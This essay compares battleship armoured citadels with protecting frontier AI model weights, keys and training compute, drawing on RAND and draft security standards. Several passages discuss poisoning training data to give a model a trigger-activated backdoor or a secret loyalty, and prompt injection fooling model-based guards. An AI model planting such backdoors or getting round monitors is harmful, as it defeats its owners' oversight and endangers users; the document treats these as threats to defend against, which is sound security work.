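# The Warship's Armoured Citadel as a Model for Protecting AI Weights and Training Compute

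## What an armoured citadel is, and what an AI company would put in one

An armoured citadel is a box of thick steel inside a warship. It encloses the spaces whose loss would destroy or cripple the ship, mainly the magazines, which hold shells and propellant, and the propulsion machinery. Designers built battleships around such boxes from the 1870s to the 1940s because no hull could carry thick armour everywhere. Similarly, a company that trains advanced AI models cannot give every laptop, office and web server the protection needed to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. It might give that protection to a small core consisting of the file that holds a finished model and the computers that train it.

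Comparing the ship with the data centre lets us look for each ship part's counterpart in AI security and ask whether it works for the same reason. The comparison makes no claim about where AI security came from. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, introduced the security levels that later work uses. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and on established computer-security frameworks.

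### Why designers rationed armour

Steel armour weighs about 40 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness, according to *Armor Part 1* (2017), a post on the battleship history blog Naval Gazing. The American battleship *Nevada*, which entered service in 1916, had side armour 13.5 inches thick. At that thickness, a piece the size of a house door weighs nearly five tons.

A ship floats only while it weighs no more than the water its hull can push aside. Every ton of armour therefore either sinks the hull deeper or reduces the weight available for guns, engines and fuel. Armour placed high also makes the ship top-heavy, and enough of it will tip the ship over. Except for a short period at the start of the ironclad era, no navy could armour a whole ship against an enemy's main guns at battle range. Naval Gazing treats even that period as an aberration, because the guns of the time were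 suited to unarmoured targets. Manufacturing also limited the supply of armour, because making it required expensive, specialised equipment and could be slow. One hardening process of the 1890s kept each plate hot against charcoal for a week or two.

### The parts of the box

The belt is a strip of thick vertical plate along each side of the ship at the waterline. Water slows shells, so few hit the ship far below the surface, but a hole near the waterline lets the sea in. *Nevada*'s belt was a little over 17 feet tall, about half of it under water.

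The armoured deck forms the top of the box. Designers made it thinner than the belt because it has to cover far more area, six times as much by the rule of thumb in Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 3*. Armoured walls across the hull, called end bulkheads, protect the box against fire from ahead and astern. The box has no armoured floor. Designers relied mostly on layers of empty or liquid-filled compartments to protect against torpedoes and mines.

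The citadel needs openings so that the ammunition stored inside can reach the guns on top. A barbette is a fixed armoured cylinder that rises from the citadel to a gun turret, and the crew hoists shells and propellant up through it. *Nevada*'s barbettes were 13 inches thick, almost as thick as the belt, because a shell that broke into one would have a path towards the magazines. The boilers also needed an opening for their exhaust, and the designers surrounded it with 13 inches of armour.

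Designers placed a compartment inside the citadel if a hit there would do serious harm to the rest of the ship. The British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 carried 80 rounds for each of its ten main guns. Each shell weighed 850 pounds, so the shells alone weighed about 300 tons, without the propellant. A gun crew burns that propellant one charge at a time, but an enemy shell that bursts in the magazine can set off the whole store at once. The explosion breaks the ship apart, as a magazine explosion did to the American battleship *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor in 1941. A hit on the machinery takes longer to prove fatal, but a ship without engines cannot manoeuvre or get away.

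Crew quarters need less armour because the crew leaves them for action stations in battle. A shell that lands there wrecks bunks and lockers, starts a fire and perhaps lets in some water, but damage-control parties can deal with this while the guns keep firing.

### From Inflexible to Nelson

Early ironclads had an armour belt along the whole waterline and a shorter armoured box amidships around the guns. In the mid-1870s the Italian navy, and then the British, shortened the belt to the length of the box.

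HMS *Inflexible*, launched in 1876, concentrated its side armour in a citadel 110 feet long, in a hull of 320 feet. The citadel held the main guns, boilers and engines behind as much as 24 inches of iron. The ends had no side armour and relied on a three-inch deck below the waterline and, above it, small compartments packed with coal, stores and cork. The designers held that the citadel alone would keep the ship afloat and upright if the ends flooded, but a former head of British warship design disputed this in the press.

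By the early 1880s gunmakers could produce six-inch guns that fired quickly enough to tear up everything outside the heavy armour. Designers responded by spreading thinner plate over more of the ship. A generation later, *Dreadnought* still followed this graded pattern, with 11 inches of armour on the main belt, 8 inches on a second belt above it, 6 inches towards the bow and 4 towards the stern. The thin plate kept out light shells and made heavy ones burst early, so the armoured deck behind it only had to stop splinters.

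The United States Navy abandoned thin armour with the battleship *Nevada*. The shipyard laid down the hull on 4 November 1912 and launched it on 11 July 1914, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nevada II (Battleship No. 36)*, the navy's official history of the ship. By then navies had armour-piercing shells that did not burst on thin plating. The designers reasoned that thin armour could now only detonate a shell that might otherwise have passed straight through, according to Navypedia, an online register of warships. They put the thickest plate the ship could carry over the vital spaces and almost none elsewhere, a scheme known as all-or-nothing armour. No navy ever built a pure version of the scheme, and *Nevada* itself had a separate eight-inch belt near the stern to protect the steering gear.

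*Nevada*'s belt ran for 400 feet, about 70 per cent of the ship's length at the waterline, while *Inflexible*'s citadel had covered about a third. Better metal accounts for much of the difference. Naval Gazing gives the improvement at each step from wrought iron to the hardened steel of the 1890s, and multiplying these suggests that 13.5 inches of the later steel would resist roughly as much as 24 inches of iron. *Nevada* therefore had at least *Inflexible*'s protection at the waterline, over nearly four times the length. The designers had also reduced what needed covering before they thickened the plate. They put ten guns into four turrets instead of the previous class's five, and they chose oil fuel, which allowed more compact boiler rooms.

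Britain followed after the First World War. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Royal Navy adopted the scheme in designs of 1921 that it never completed, and then in the two ships of the *Nelson* class. Buoyancy already limited how much a battleship could weigh, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 added a cap of 35,000 tons. The *Nelson* designers put all three main turrets ahead of the bridge, which made the ships awkward to handle in a high wind but shortened the citadel enough to allow a 14-inch belt beside the magazines.

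### Weights and training compute

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. A language model's training starts with weights that do nothing useful. Computers feed text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The model's abilities lie in the resulting values. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, together with the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together.

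RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, and the costs explain why. Its report puts training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes theft attractive. Someone who copies the file skips the research, data collection and long computation, and needs only some chips and the architecture. They can also alter the weights. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, noted that safeguards are easier to remove from models whose weights are open to everyone.

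In 2024 RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An intruder who reaches the machine room could copy that onto a portable drive. Sending that much data over a network is conspicuous, and RAND considers the size an advantage for the defender. The architecture is much smaller, and an engineer could memorise it and leave.

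The citadel is only for weights that a company means to keep private. Guarding one copy of the weights achieves nothing if the company has published them. The American telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses the term "open foundation model" for certain powerful models whose weights the public can download.

The company would also put its training compute inside the citadel. This consists of thousands of specialised chips, the fast network through which they exchange results, and the power and cooling that keep them running. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, meaning that a single GPU, the usual type of AI chip, would have needed thousands of years to do the work. If the weights correspond to the magazine, the cluster corresponds to the engine room, which is also bulky, hot, and dependent on supplies from outside. The match is loose because a ship's magazine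 and engine room are separate, whereas during training the weights sit in the memory of those same chips and change constantly.

The internet connection between a commercial model and its customers is also something like a barbette, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out all day. RAND says this demand limits how far a company can isolate its models.

Work on building such a core is recent. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025), on data centres and model weights, described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who aimed to give American AI companies, within three years, the option of security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level of security, and its isolated Weight Enclave is the closest thing AI security has to a citadel.

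### What the protection is for

Security engineers usually divide their work into three aims, and a model needs all of them.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. It fails when someone copies the weights without permission. By 2024 this had happened to at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, and the copies could not be recalled. RAND cited press reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

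Integrity means that nobody changes the data or the system without permission. Suppose an intruder gets into the training cluster and adds examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The intruder has stolen nothing, and the model may pass its ordinary tests, but its owner can no longer rely on it.

Availability means the owner can use the system when needed. An attacker can halt a training run by shutting down the cooling, or destroy what the training produced by erasing every copy of the weights.

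A warship's armour mostly protects availability, by keeping the guns firing and the engines turning. For AI weights, confidentiality has had the most attention, and RAND limited its report to theft and copying while acknowledging that the other aims matter. The barrier around a set of weights therefore has to keep something in, whereas a ship's armoured belt keeps shells out. A theft may also go unnoticed, unlike a magazine explosion, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

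### Why the barrier might be non-learned

A component is non-learned if engineers specified it directly, as hardware or conventional code, so that other people can inspect the design and sometimes prove what it will do. One example is an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, which carries data one way whatever software runs on either side. Another is a short program that counts the bytes leaving a building and cuts the line at a fixed total. A trained model is learned because engineers write only its training procedure, which then produces the weights that determine its behaviour.

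A company could use a trained model as the guard. It might read outgoing traffic and block whatever looked like theft, and it would detect things that a byte counter can't. But there are reasons to hesitate before relying on it as the barrier itself. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report found that researchers still understand too little about how models function, and that people can get around their safeguards, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting text that a model treats as an instruction. An input that fools the model inside the core might also fool a guard trained on similar data. The company would also have to protect the guard's own weights.

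An advantage of steel plate is that engineers can test it and expect the next plate to behave in much the same way. For *Inflexible*, the Royal Navy had HMS *Nettle* fire 64-pounder shells into full-scale replicas of the cork-filled compartments at the ship's ends. A barrier that does not rely on machine learning brings computer security closer to that predictability. One existing approach is confidential computing, in which the processor shields code and data from the rest of the machine. The *Confidential Inference Paper* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how to run a model this way to protect users' data, the weights and architecture, or both.

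A wall built from non-learned parts can still be insecure, because ordinary programs have bugs and chips have design flaws. Engineers can inspect such a wall, but that helps only if they do. The wall is also crude, since the byte counter cannot distinguish a customer's answer from a fragment of stolen weights of the same length. A company would therefore probably want trained monitors as well, placed where a mistake by one of them does not give access to the core.

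## Choosing what goes inside: weights, keys and know-how

A company can't decide where to put its barrier until it knows what belongs behind it. Battleship designers decided what to armour by asking of each compartment whether the navy would lose the ship if a hit destroyed that compartment alone.

### The naval test

A ship's magazine, but not its crew quarters, clearly belongs inside the citadel. Steering gear is one of the harder cases. It contains nothing explosive and takes up little room, but rudder damage led to the loss of the German battleship *Bismarck* in 1941 and the Japanese *Hiei* in 1942.

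For a long time, warship designers put engines, guns and stores wherever they fitted best, and armour specialists then tried to cover whatever looked important. The armour they wanted was too heavy for the hull, so naval architects made them cut it. With all-or-nothing armour, designers decided what to protect first. They ranked every system by how badly the ship needed it, worked out what each one depended on, and moved the essential systems close together before anyone drew the armour.

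*Military Characteristics and Ordnance Design* (Leary, 1922) describes how the US Navy made these decisions. A board of senior officers fixed the type of ship, its speed, its guns and its general level of protection. One bureau then sketched several versions and calculated the weight of armour in each. A second bureau compared the sketches with the results of firing trials. If the protection looked inadequate, it could ask for more weight or propose a different arrangement.

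Leary wrote that before distributing armour, designers had to know how likely each part of the ship was to be hit, what kind of projectile the armour must resist, and what that projectile would do to it. They then divided the available weight on the all-or-nothing principle. Leary reckoned that at modern ranges the side armour would take at most a quarter of the hits, but he still wanted it thicker than the deck because a shell fired from close by could strike it squarely and at high speed.

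The designers also protected some things outside the box. *Naval Ordnance* (1937), a US Navy textbook, lists armour on the turrets and on the conning tower, the post from which officers commanded in battle. *The Vital Function Concept in the Design of Naval Ships*, a later paper from the navy's ship engineering centre, gives a procedure for listing a ship's functions and finding the vulnerable parts of each. Designers who use it can find parts they would miss by touring the compartments. For example, steering needs a rudder, a motor and the power cable between the generator and the motor, and cutting the cable does as much harm as wrecking the motor.

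All of this assumes the ship can survive damage outside the citadel. Navies thought that assumption was sound for shellfire. According to *Protection Against Underwater Attack* (1923), an article in an American naval journal, protection against shells was in most cases completely effective if it kept them out of the vital parts. The assumption was less safe for torpedoes, because nobody knew how to keep the explosion out of the ship once a torpedo had gone off against the hull.

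### The same test for an AI company

An AI company needs a longer test because an intruder can copy or alter an asset, whereas a shell can only destroy it. Copying and altering do different kinds of harm. The company can restore some assets from a backup within hours. It also has to ask whether a barrier can contain an asset at all, since employees take their ideas home with them. A naval designer hardly needed to consider this because a magazine stays where the shipyard put it.

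For the main assets the answers look roughly like this:

| Asset | If an attacker copies it | If an attacker alters it | Can the company replace it? | Can a wall hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | The attacker can run and modify the model | Users get a damaged or secretly hostile model | Yes, from a backup, but it cannot recall a stolen copy | Yes: the file is huge and few people need to touch it |
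| Encryption keys | An encrypted copy of the weights becomes usable | The company may lock itself out of its own weights | Easily, but new keys do not protect copies already taken | Yes, inside a hardware device |
| Signing keys | The attacker's code passes as approved code | Machines may reject good code or accept bad code | Easily, once the company notices | Yes, inside a hardware device |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Late ones are nearly as useful as the finished model | Training resumes from a corrupted state | Yes, by repeating part of the run | Yes, but they pile up |
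| Training code | Rivals see how the company trains its models | The next model may come out wrong | Easily, from other copies | Partly: many engineers work on it every day |
| Algorithmic insights | The attacker can build better models of its own | A false result wastes research time | The company keeps the idea but loses its lead | Barely: people carry it in their heads |
| Training data | The attacker saves the work of collecting and cleaning it | The next model may learn hidden behaviour | The public part yes, the private part slowly | Partly: much of it comes from the open web |
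| Model outputs | A rival can train on them (distillation) | A user gets a false answer | Yes, by running the model again | No: customers pay to receive them |

The entries are judgements, and those for code and data depend on how a company works. But the weights clearly belong in the core, since they score high on harm and are easy to confine.

Keys also belong inside the citadel, though for a different reason. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long and would fit in a text message, so its size gives no protection. But nobody needs to see the key, because a tamper-resistant device can use it to decrypt a file or sign a program on request without ever releasing it. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that organisations routinely protect the keys that secure internet connections depend on, even though a thief could make billions from them.

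The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let only cryptographically signed code run in the Weight Enclave, so anyone with the signing key could approve a program that copies the weights. The standard would also require two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those on protected weights or the keys to them. For weight operations, one of the two must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. One way to enforce two-person approval is to split a secret so that neither person holds all of it.

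Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. An early checkpoint is worth little, but one from the last week of a run has most of the finished model's value. A run that saved two terabytes every three hours for ninety days would leave 720 copies, and each late copy would need the same protection as the final file. The company could delete most of them, much as *Nevada*'s designers reduced the number of turrets before thickening the plate. But it would lose some evidence of tampering, which can show up as a sudden drop in quality between two snapshots.

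### Covered models and the draft standard's list

Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of critical asset. The first is "covered models", which are frontier models that pass the capability thresholds the company itself designates as requiring SL5 protection. The others are research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models, inputs that an attacker could use to plant hidden behaviour, and outputs from which a rival could reconstruct a model's abilities.

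The definition of a covered model depends on what the model can do, which seems the right basis. A small model could qualify if it gives real help with designing weapons, and a huge one could be excluded if it isn't worth stealing. An unfinished model would also count once it passed a threshold, so the company would have to test it during training or treat every checkpoint as covered from the start.

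This approach is vulnerable because the company sets the threshold. Protection at this level slows research, so a company in a close race has a reason to set the threshold just above its current best model. Naval designers were less able to fool themselves about what needed protection, because the danger of propellant didn't depend on how they classified it.

An asset on the list can still stay outside the innermost wall. The draft describes an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside networks) that may span several sites and where most research takes place. The Weight Enclave, a smaller area within it, contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights because they train, run or adjust the models or examine their inner workings. Researchers must write, test and sign code elsewhere before running it in the enclave. Even experiments that the models themselves design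 and carry out run in the wider network.

The choice of assets also affects how the building is constructed. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for building rooms where people handle secret information. Which rules apply depends on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and the theft of research methods.

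### Know-how that resists a box

Research methods are the hardest item to place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to cover these methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight might concern the system's architecture, the later training that makes a model useful, or a cheaper way to run it. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is public.

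The researchers drew their evidence from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, follow-up interviews and a literature search. Twenty experts on AI research, safety and security took part, half of them in person. They judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strength, from lone amateurs to top-priority state operations, and which defences would help. The researchers turned yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets of scores to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or too strong.

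The resulting catalogue lists 44 methods of attack. Most also threaten weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing an employee into conversation, learning from a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Any of these might be enough to steal an idea, though not two terabytes of weights. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords. They worried most about staff who talk too freely at conferences or parties and staff whom an intelligence service has recruited.

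Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights are hard to centralise. The same training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document, in a message between colleagues and in someone's memory. Keeping weights on servers and never on laptops is a fairly basic rule that removes whole categories of attack, but no such rule is available for ideas. Some of the most valuable insights are also easy to steal. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

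The study sets out five insight security levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker:

- Level 1 adds a few measures, such as intrusion detection, to the basic protection for weights.
- Level 2 closes common gaps and limits sensitive research to the teams that need it.
- Level 3 turns that habit into formal compartments with access lists, and adds a programme to detect disloyal staff.
- Level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically, shields rooms against stray radio signals and restricts foreign travel.
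- Level 5 bars anyone from belonging to two of the top compartments, forbids remote work on the insights and provides living quarters on site.

These levels are based more on expert judgement than on counts of real thefts, and the experts disagreed. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

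The central recommendation is to divide knowledge into compartments, much as naval designers used layered compartments to protect ships against torpedoes. The analogy is imperfect because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several teams, whereas a ship gains nothing from a flooded compartment. A company that divides its knowledge finely enough to frustrate a spy will also slow its own work.

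### Are weights the right thing to guard?

Soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, conceded that protecting everything against the most capable states would be too burdensome. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none could accept measures that halved its research speed. He therefore chose weights as something a company could protect while staying competitive. Almost all uses of a model, even by the company's own researchers, work through a controlled interface and need no direct access to the weights file. The file is also enormous. Copying out a trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 32,000 years, while an algorithmic secret may take only a sentence or two to pass on.

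Brundage adds that leaked methods only matter because people use them on computing hardware to make better weights or to get more out of existing ones. This is the less convincing part of his case, because a state with plenty of chips can use a leaked method to train its own weights, however well the original weights are protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, rather than providing a single model as stolen weights do, but is little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. So a weights-first policy protects better against a thief who could run a large model but not train one than against a rival with a large AI industry.

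Muffett makes a more sweeping objection in *“Securing Model Weights” Considered Pointless*. He expects protecting weights to matter less as models improve, and compares it with failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, the spread of cryptography and the copying of music. But record companies have to give every customer a copy of the music, and AT&T licensed the Unix source to universities, whereas a company that sells answers from a model never has to hand over the weights. Cryptography spread largely as published ideas, so that example is more relevant to protecting insights than weights.

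Others think AI companies should guard more than their weights. One developer, who worked for about six years on an air-gapped network and draws on experience in the Israeli army, wants AI companies to do their engineering on air-gapped networks and to keep their methods secret from states too. The developer says people in the army kept its secrets because they understood why secrecy mattered. The developer also argues for starting early, because a company that isolates its network now can still let people work from home while it tries out secure offices near where they live, whereas one that waits for an emergency will ban home working. Critics reply that staff would lose access to many outside AI tools, and that companies could use secrecy as an excuse to tell the public less.

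In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that methods needed strong protection years before weights did, because companies were already inventing the techniques that later models would depend on. He thought only dozens of people in a company needed the details of a given breakthrough. His best example of successful secrecy is the trading firm, which keeps its advantage even though its staff could give it away in an hour's conversation.

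These examples show that organisations can sometimes keep compact secrets, but not that an AI company could do so without unacceptable sacrifices. An army can imprison people who leak secrets. A trading firm doesn't have to offer its method to the public in a product, whereas outsiders can partly infer some AI techniques from a model's answers and speed. However, a company can protect different secrets to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to protect weights at the fourth of RAND's security levels and insights only at the second, if the company thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

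These arguments all concern copying. In *Why Securing AI Model Weights Isn't Enough*, an essay for the newsletter The Substrate, Banerjee of the policy institute IAPS argues that security work has neglected tampering. He distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour. Performance tests catch sabotage fairly well. An attacker might subvert a model by giving it a backdoor, which makes it behave badly only in response to a trigger, or a secret loyalty, which leads it to serve the attacker in every situation.

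Banerjee is unsure how much backdoors matter. One that worked on all American software would probably show up in testing, and one that waited for an obscure phrase would affect only the few programs that contained it. He worries more about secret loyalties. His argument there assumes that someone can reliably train a loyalty into a model and that others would struggle to prove its presence. He finds both assumptions plausible but says he is fairly uncertain. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends new American research programmes on detecting subverted models, which suggests that good tests are still some way off.

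If Banerjee is right, training data moves up the list of things to protect, since poisoned data is the main route to subversion. He suggests keeping a signed record of how the company trained the model and on what data, with a checksum at every stage, and regularly comparing the weights in use with a reference hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset could stay outside the core, with only its 32-byte hash inside. Comparing the weights with their reference hash would also expose an attacker who swapped the finished weights. Hashing can't help if the web pages were already poisoned when the company collected them, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the data since.

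### How long a stolen model keeps its value

If better models arrive within months and methods leak anyway, a thief may gain little from any single set of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. By a rough calculation at that rate, if a stolen model cost $200 million to train, roughly RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra, a rival starting from scratch could match it for about $70 million a year later and $25 million after two years.

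Meanwhile, the owner keeps training new models. The same report estimates that the computing used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and that better methods make computing three times as effective each year. Together these multiply effective computing by about fifteen a year, so six months after the theft the owner's newest model would have been trained with nearly four times as much effective computing as the stolen one.

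The falling price of building a competing model depends on the rival knowing the new methods. If those methods leak quickly, stealing weights saves less money, because the rival can build a model cheaply. If they stay secret, stolen weights keep their value for longer, because the thief has no other way to get the same abilities. A company that protected its know-how would therefore give thieves a stronger reason to steal its weights.

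Brundage replies that, whatever the rate of decline, some weights will always be worth protecting, either because they cost billions or because the company trained them on very sensitive data. The company needs to have built the protections by the time it has such weights. He also argues that a copy distilled from a model's answers may fall short of the original, so some attackers will still want the original weights.

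A stolen model that could do AI research would not lose its value merely because its owner had built a better one, since the thief could use it to develop successors. *Situational Awareness* conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. Aschenbrenner feared the theft of an automated researcher. Thiergart and colleagues likewise give a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary case for SL5. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and a thief with fewer chips than the owner might still fall behind.

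Commercial value is also a poor guide to danger. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon remains just as helpful after its successor comes out. A company would have to check what harm someone could still do with an old model before moving it out of the core to make room.

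## Thick armour or none: the case for concentrating protection

*Nevada*'s designers left about 30 per cent of the waterline without side armour so that the belt over the rest could be thicker. They did this because a given weight of steel keeps out bigger shells when it covers less of the ship, and because a heavy shell can do more damage if it hits armour of medium thickness than if it hits none. Simple arithmetic supports the first reason, but the second depends on how shells work, and there is much less evidence for it.

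### The weight of *Nevada*'s belt

The belt was about 400 feet long, 17.4 feet deep and 13.5 inches thick. At 40 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness, a square foot of it weighed 540 pounds. One side of the ship therefore carried

400 × 17.4 × 540 = about 3.76 million pounds,

or 1,680 long tons of 2,240 pounds each. The two sides together carried about 3,360 tons, roughly an eighth of the ship's designed displacement of 27,500 tons. This ignores the taper. The plates thinned to 8 inches at their lower edge, so the real belt weighed somewhat less.

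Suppose the designers had run the same steel along the whole 575-foot waterline, at the same depth. Its thickness would have been

13.5 × 400 ÷ 575 = about 9.4 inches.

Keeping the armour at its full 13.5 inches from bow to stern would have added 1,470 tons. The designers couldn't build a bigger ship to carry it, because Congress had approved the money on estimates based on the previous class, and that limited the design to about 27,000 tons.

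Armour 13.5 inches thick over part of the ship is better than 9.4 inches over all of it only against shells that can pierce between 9.4 and 13.5 inches. These shells get through the even belt anywhere, including beside the magazines, but the concentrated belt stops them. Against weaker shells, concentrating the armour is worse, because the even belt would stop them everywhere, while the concentrated design lets them tear open the bare ends. Stronger shells get through both belts.

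The American designers accepted this because they expected to fight at very long range. NavWeaps quotes the naval historian Norman Friedman, who explains that a shell fired from that distance might land anywhere on a ship. An enemy would therefore fire mainly armour-piercing shells, since high-explosive ones would be useless against a thick belt or deck. At about the same time, the Royal Navy concluded instead that heavy high-explosive shells would do great damage to unarmoured parts, and it went on using medium armour to keep them out.

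### Armour that sets off the shell

An armour-piercing shell is nearly all steel. The Japanese navy's 14-inch shell of the Second World War weighed 1,485 pounds and contained 24.5 pounds of explosive. That small charge does the most harm deep inside a ship, so the shell has a delayed fuse in its base. Hitting armour starts the fuse, and the shell keeps moving until the delay runs out.

The US Navy's official report *USS South Dakota BB57 Gunfire Damage* (Bureau of Ships, 1947) puts the delay of American fuses at 0.02 to 0.035 seconds. At 1,500 feet per second, a shell travels 30 to 50 feet in that time, or less if the armour plate slows it. *Nevada* was 95 feet wide, so a shell that came through the side would burst somewhere between a third of the way across and the middle.

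Ordinary hull plating may not jolt a shell hard enough to start its fuse. The shell then passes right through the ship, leaving two holes and damaging whatever it hits on the way. A plate six or eight inches thick starts the fuse reliably but doesn't stop the shell. Friedman writes that armour of intermediate thickness "would serve only as a burster".

*Dreadnought*'s medium armour had made more sense because, as Naval Gazing points out, nobody had an effective delay fuse when the British designed the ship. Delay fuses arrived soon afterwards, and shells then exploded in the middle of the ship instead of just behind the plate.

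### The firing trials against *Baden*

The Royal Navy tested its new shells on a real battleship, the German *Baden*. Its crew had tried to scuttle it with the rest of the German fleet in British custody in 1919, but British sailors ran it aground before it could sink. *Progress in Gunnery Material, 1921* (1921), an internal Royal Navy volume, includes the gunnery school's account of what each round did.

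On 2 February 1921 *Terror*, a monitor (a ship built to carry a few very large guns), moored 500 yards from the target ship, *Baden*, and fired 17 rounds from one 15-inch gun. The gunners reduced the propellant so that each shell struck at 1,550 feet per second, the speed it would normally have at 15,500 yards. The navy had tilted *Baden* 11 degrees towards the gun so that the shells struck at roughly the angle of shells falling from long range. It did this by removing coal and armour from the far side and flooding compartments on the near side.

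| Target | Thickness | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret roofs | 4 in | 5 | All struck at a glancing angle; one made a hole |
| Side armour, forward and around the smaller guns | 7 in | 4 | All went through and burst 20 to 53 ft further on |
| Main belt | 10 in | 2 | Both went through, bursting after 7 ft and 38 ft |
| Barbettes, turret front, conning tower | 13.75 in or more | 4 | Two went through; the armour kept out two |
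| Deck above the smaller guns | Not a test of thick plate | 2 | Aimed at the 7 in armour but went high |

The seven-inch plates failed every time. Three of the shells burst inside the ship, and one burst as it left through the far side. Historians usually cite this result as a main reason the Royal Navy copied the American scheme.

Thicker armour did better but still let shells through. One shell went through a barbette, and another went through the front of a turret but failed to explode. The armour kept out two others, but one was not designed for such thick plate and the other, an armour-piercing shell, struck 30 degrees from perpendicular. *Nevada*'s 13.5-inch belt would probably also have failed under these conditions. The trial supports concentration only to the extent that thick plate had some chance of stopping a shell, while thin plate had none.

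The two shells fired at the ten-inch belt were of the same type and struck at similar angles, but they did very different damage because of their fuses. In one, the fuse acted too early and the shell burst 7 feet behind the plate, where the armoured deck and a bulkhead less than an inch thick contained the explosion. Designers of graded armour had once expected every heavy shell to behave this way. The other shell travelled 38 feet, broke through the deck, damaged three boiler rooms and put two boilers out of action.

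However, the gunners fired no armour-piercing shell at an unarmoured part of the ship, so the trial can't show whether seven inches of armour is worse than none. The faulty round still tore open the upper deck. By the next morning bad weather had stopped the salvage work, and the sea came in through that hole and then through the gun ports until *Baden* settled on the bottom.

The navy raised the ship and used it again. Royal Museums Greenwich's catalogue entry for *Study of the former German battleship 'Baden', listing and under fire*, a sketch of the trials, records 14 more hits in August from another monitor, *Erebus*. The shells performed worse this time. One armour-piercing shell failed to explode, and two semi-armour-piercing shells seem to have broken up on impact.

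### Four ships under fire

NavWeaps judges that all-or-nothing armour succeeded in the Second World War and graded armour did not, but it acknowledges that few ships had either type tested in battle.

The British *Hood*, a ship with graded armour, blew up in May 1941 under fire from *Bismarck*. According to NavWeaps, a shell most probably passed through the thinner upper belt and reached a magazine, though nobody saw its path inside the ship. An all-or-nothing design is meant to close that route by placing a thick deck level with the top of the thick belt, so that a shell arriving above the belt still has to get through heavy armour.

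*Bismarck* also had graded armour. British ships caught it three days later, when it could no longer steer, and wrecked nearly everything above the armoured deck. NavWeaps attributes this damage to the medium-thickness upper belt, which set off armour-piercing shells as they came through. Yet few if any heavy shells seem to have reached the space below that deck, so the graded scheme arguably protected the most important part of the ship.

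The Japanese warship *Hiei* fought American cruisers and destroyers at very close range off Guadalcanal in the early hours of 13 November 1942. Armour-piercing shells from a cruiser went through the medium armour around *Hiei*'s smaller guns and started serious fires. Another hit disabled the steering, and aircraft finished the ship off after daybreak.

*South Dakota*, the one all-or-nothing ship of the four, came under fire in the same waters two nights later. Japanese ships lit it up with searchlights at about 5,800 yards and hit it almost at once. Histories often give 27 hits. The Bureau of Ships counted at least 26, most of them from 8-inch guns, and found that no shell had entered the citadel. A 14-inch shell burst against a barbette 17.3 inches thick and dug out an inch and a half of it. Flooding tilted the ship by three quarters of a degree, and the crew corrected the tilt by moving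 fuel oil. The hits above the armour killed dozens of men and knocked out nearly all the radar.

The Bureau thought the damage surprisingly light for so many hits, and explained that most of the shells had gone through the ship without exploding. This is weaker support for leaving the upper works bare than it seems, because the larger Japanese armour-piercing shells had a long fuse delay. The Bureau put it at 0.4 seconds, more than ten times the American figure. Their designers wanted a shell that fell short to carry on under water and burst beneath the belt. At 1,500 feet per second, a shell would travel 600 feet in that time, and *South Dakota* was 108 feet wide.

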